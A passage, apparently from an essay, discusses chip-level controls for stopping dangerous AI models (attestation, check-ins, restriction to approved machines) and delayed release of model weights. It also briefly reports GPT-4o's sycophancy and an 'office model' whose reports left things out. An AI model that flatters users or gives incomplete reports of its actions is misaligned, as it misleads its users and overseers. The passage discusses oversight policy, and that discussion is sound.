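Gomes prefers to build the controls into the chips. Future AI chips could regularly prove that they were following agreed rules, and lose some capabilities if they failed to check in. The most capable models could be restricted to approved machines, so that nobody could run extra copies. In principle, this would let countries run models themselves while keeping a way to stop a dangerous one. But existing chips, which lack these controls, will keep working for years, and small models can run on ordinary computers. Gomes suggests that a group of states could share the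 power to stop a model, but they would have to agree on which models were dangerous.

As a compromise, a developer could already delay releasing a new model's weights by hosting it for six months, testing its likely derivatives and collecting reports from operators. Researchers and smaller countries would get the weights later but could still keep them. A rival might publish a similar model in the meantime, and six months isn't always long enough to find problems. OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's sycophancy within days of the launch, but the developer of the office model took two years to find out what its reports left out.
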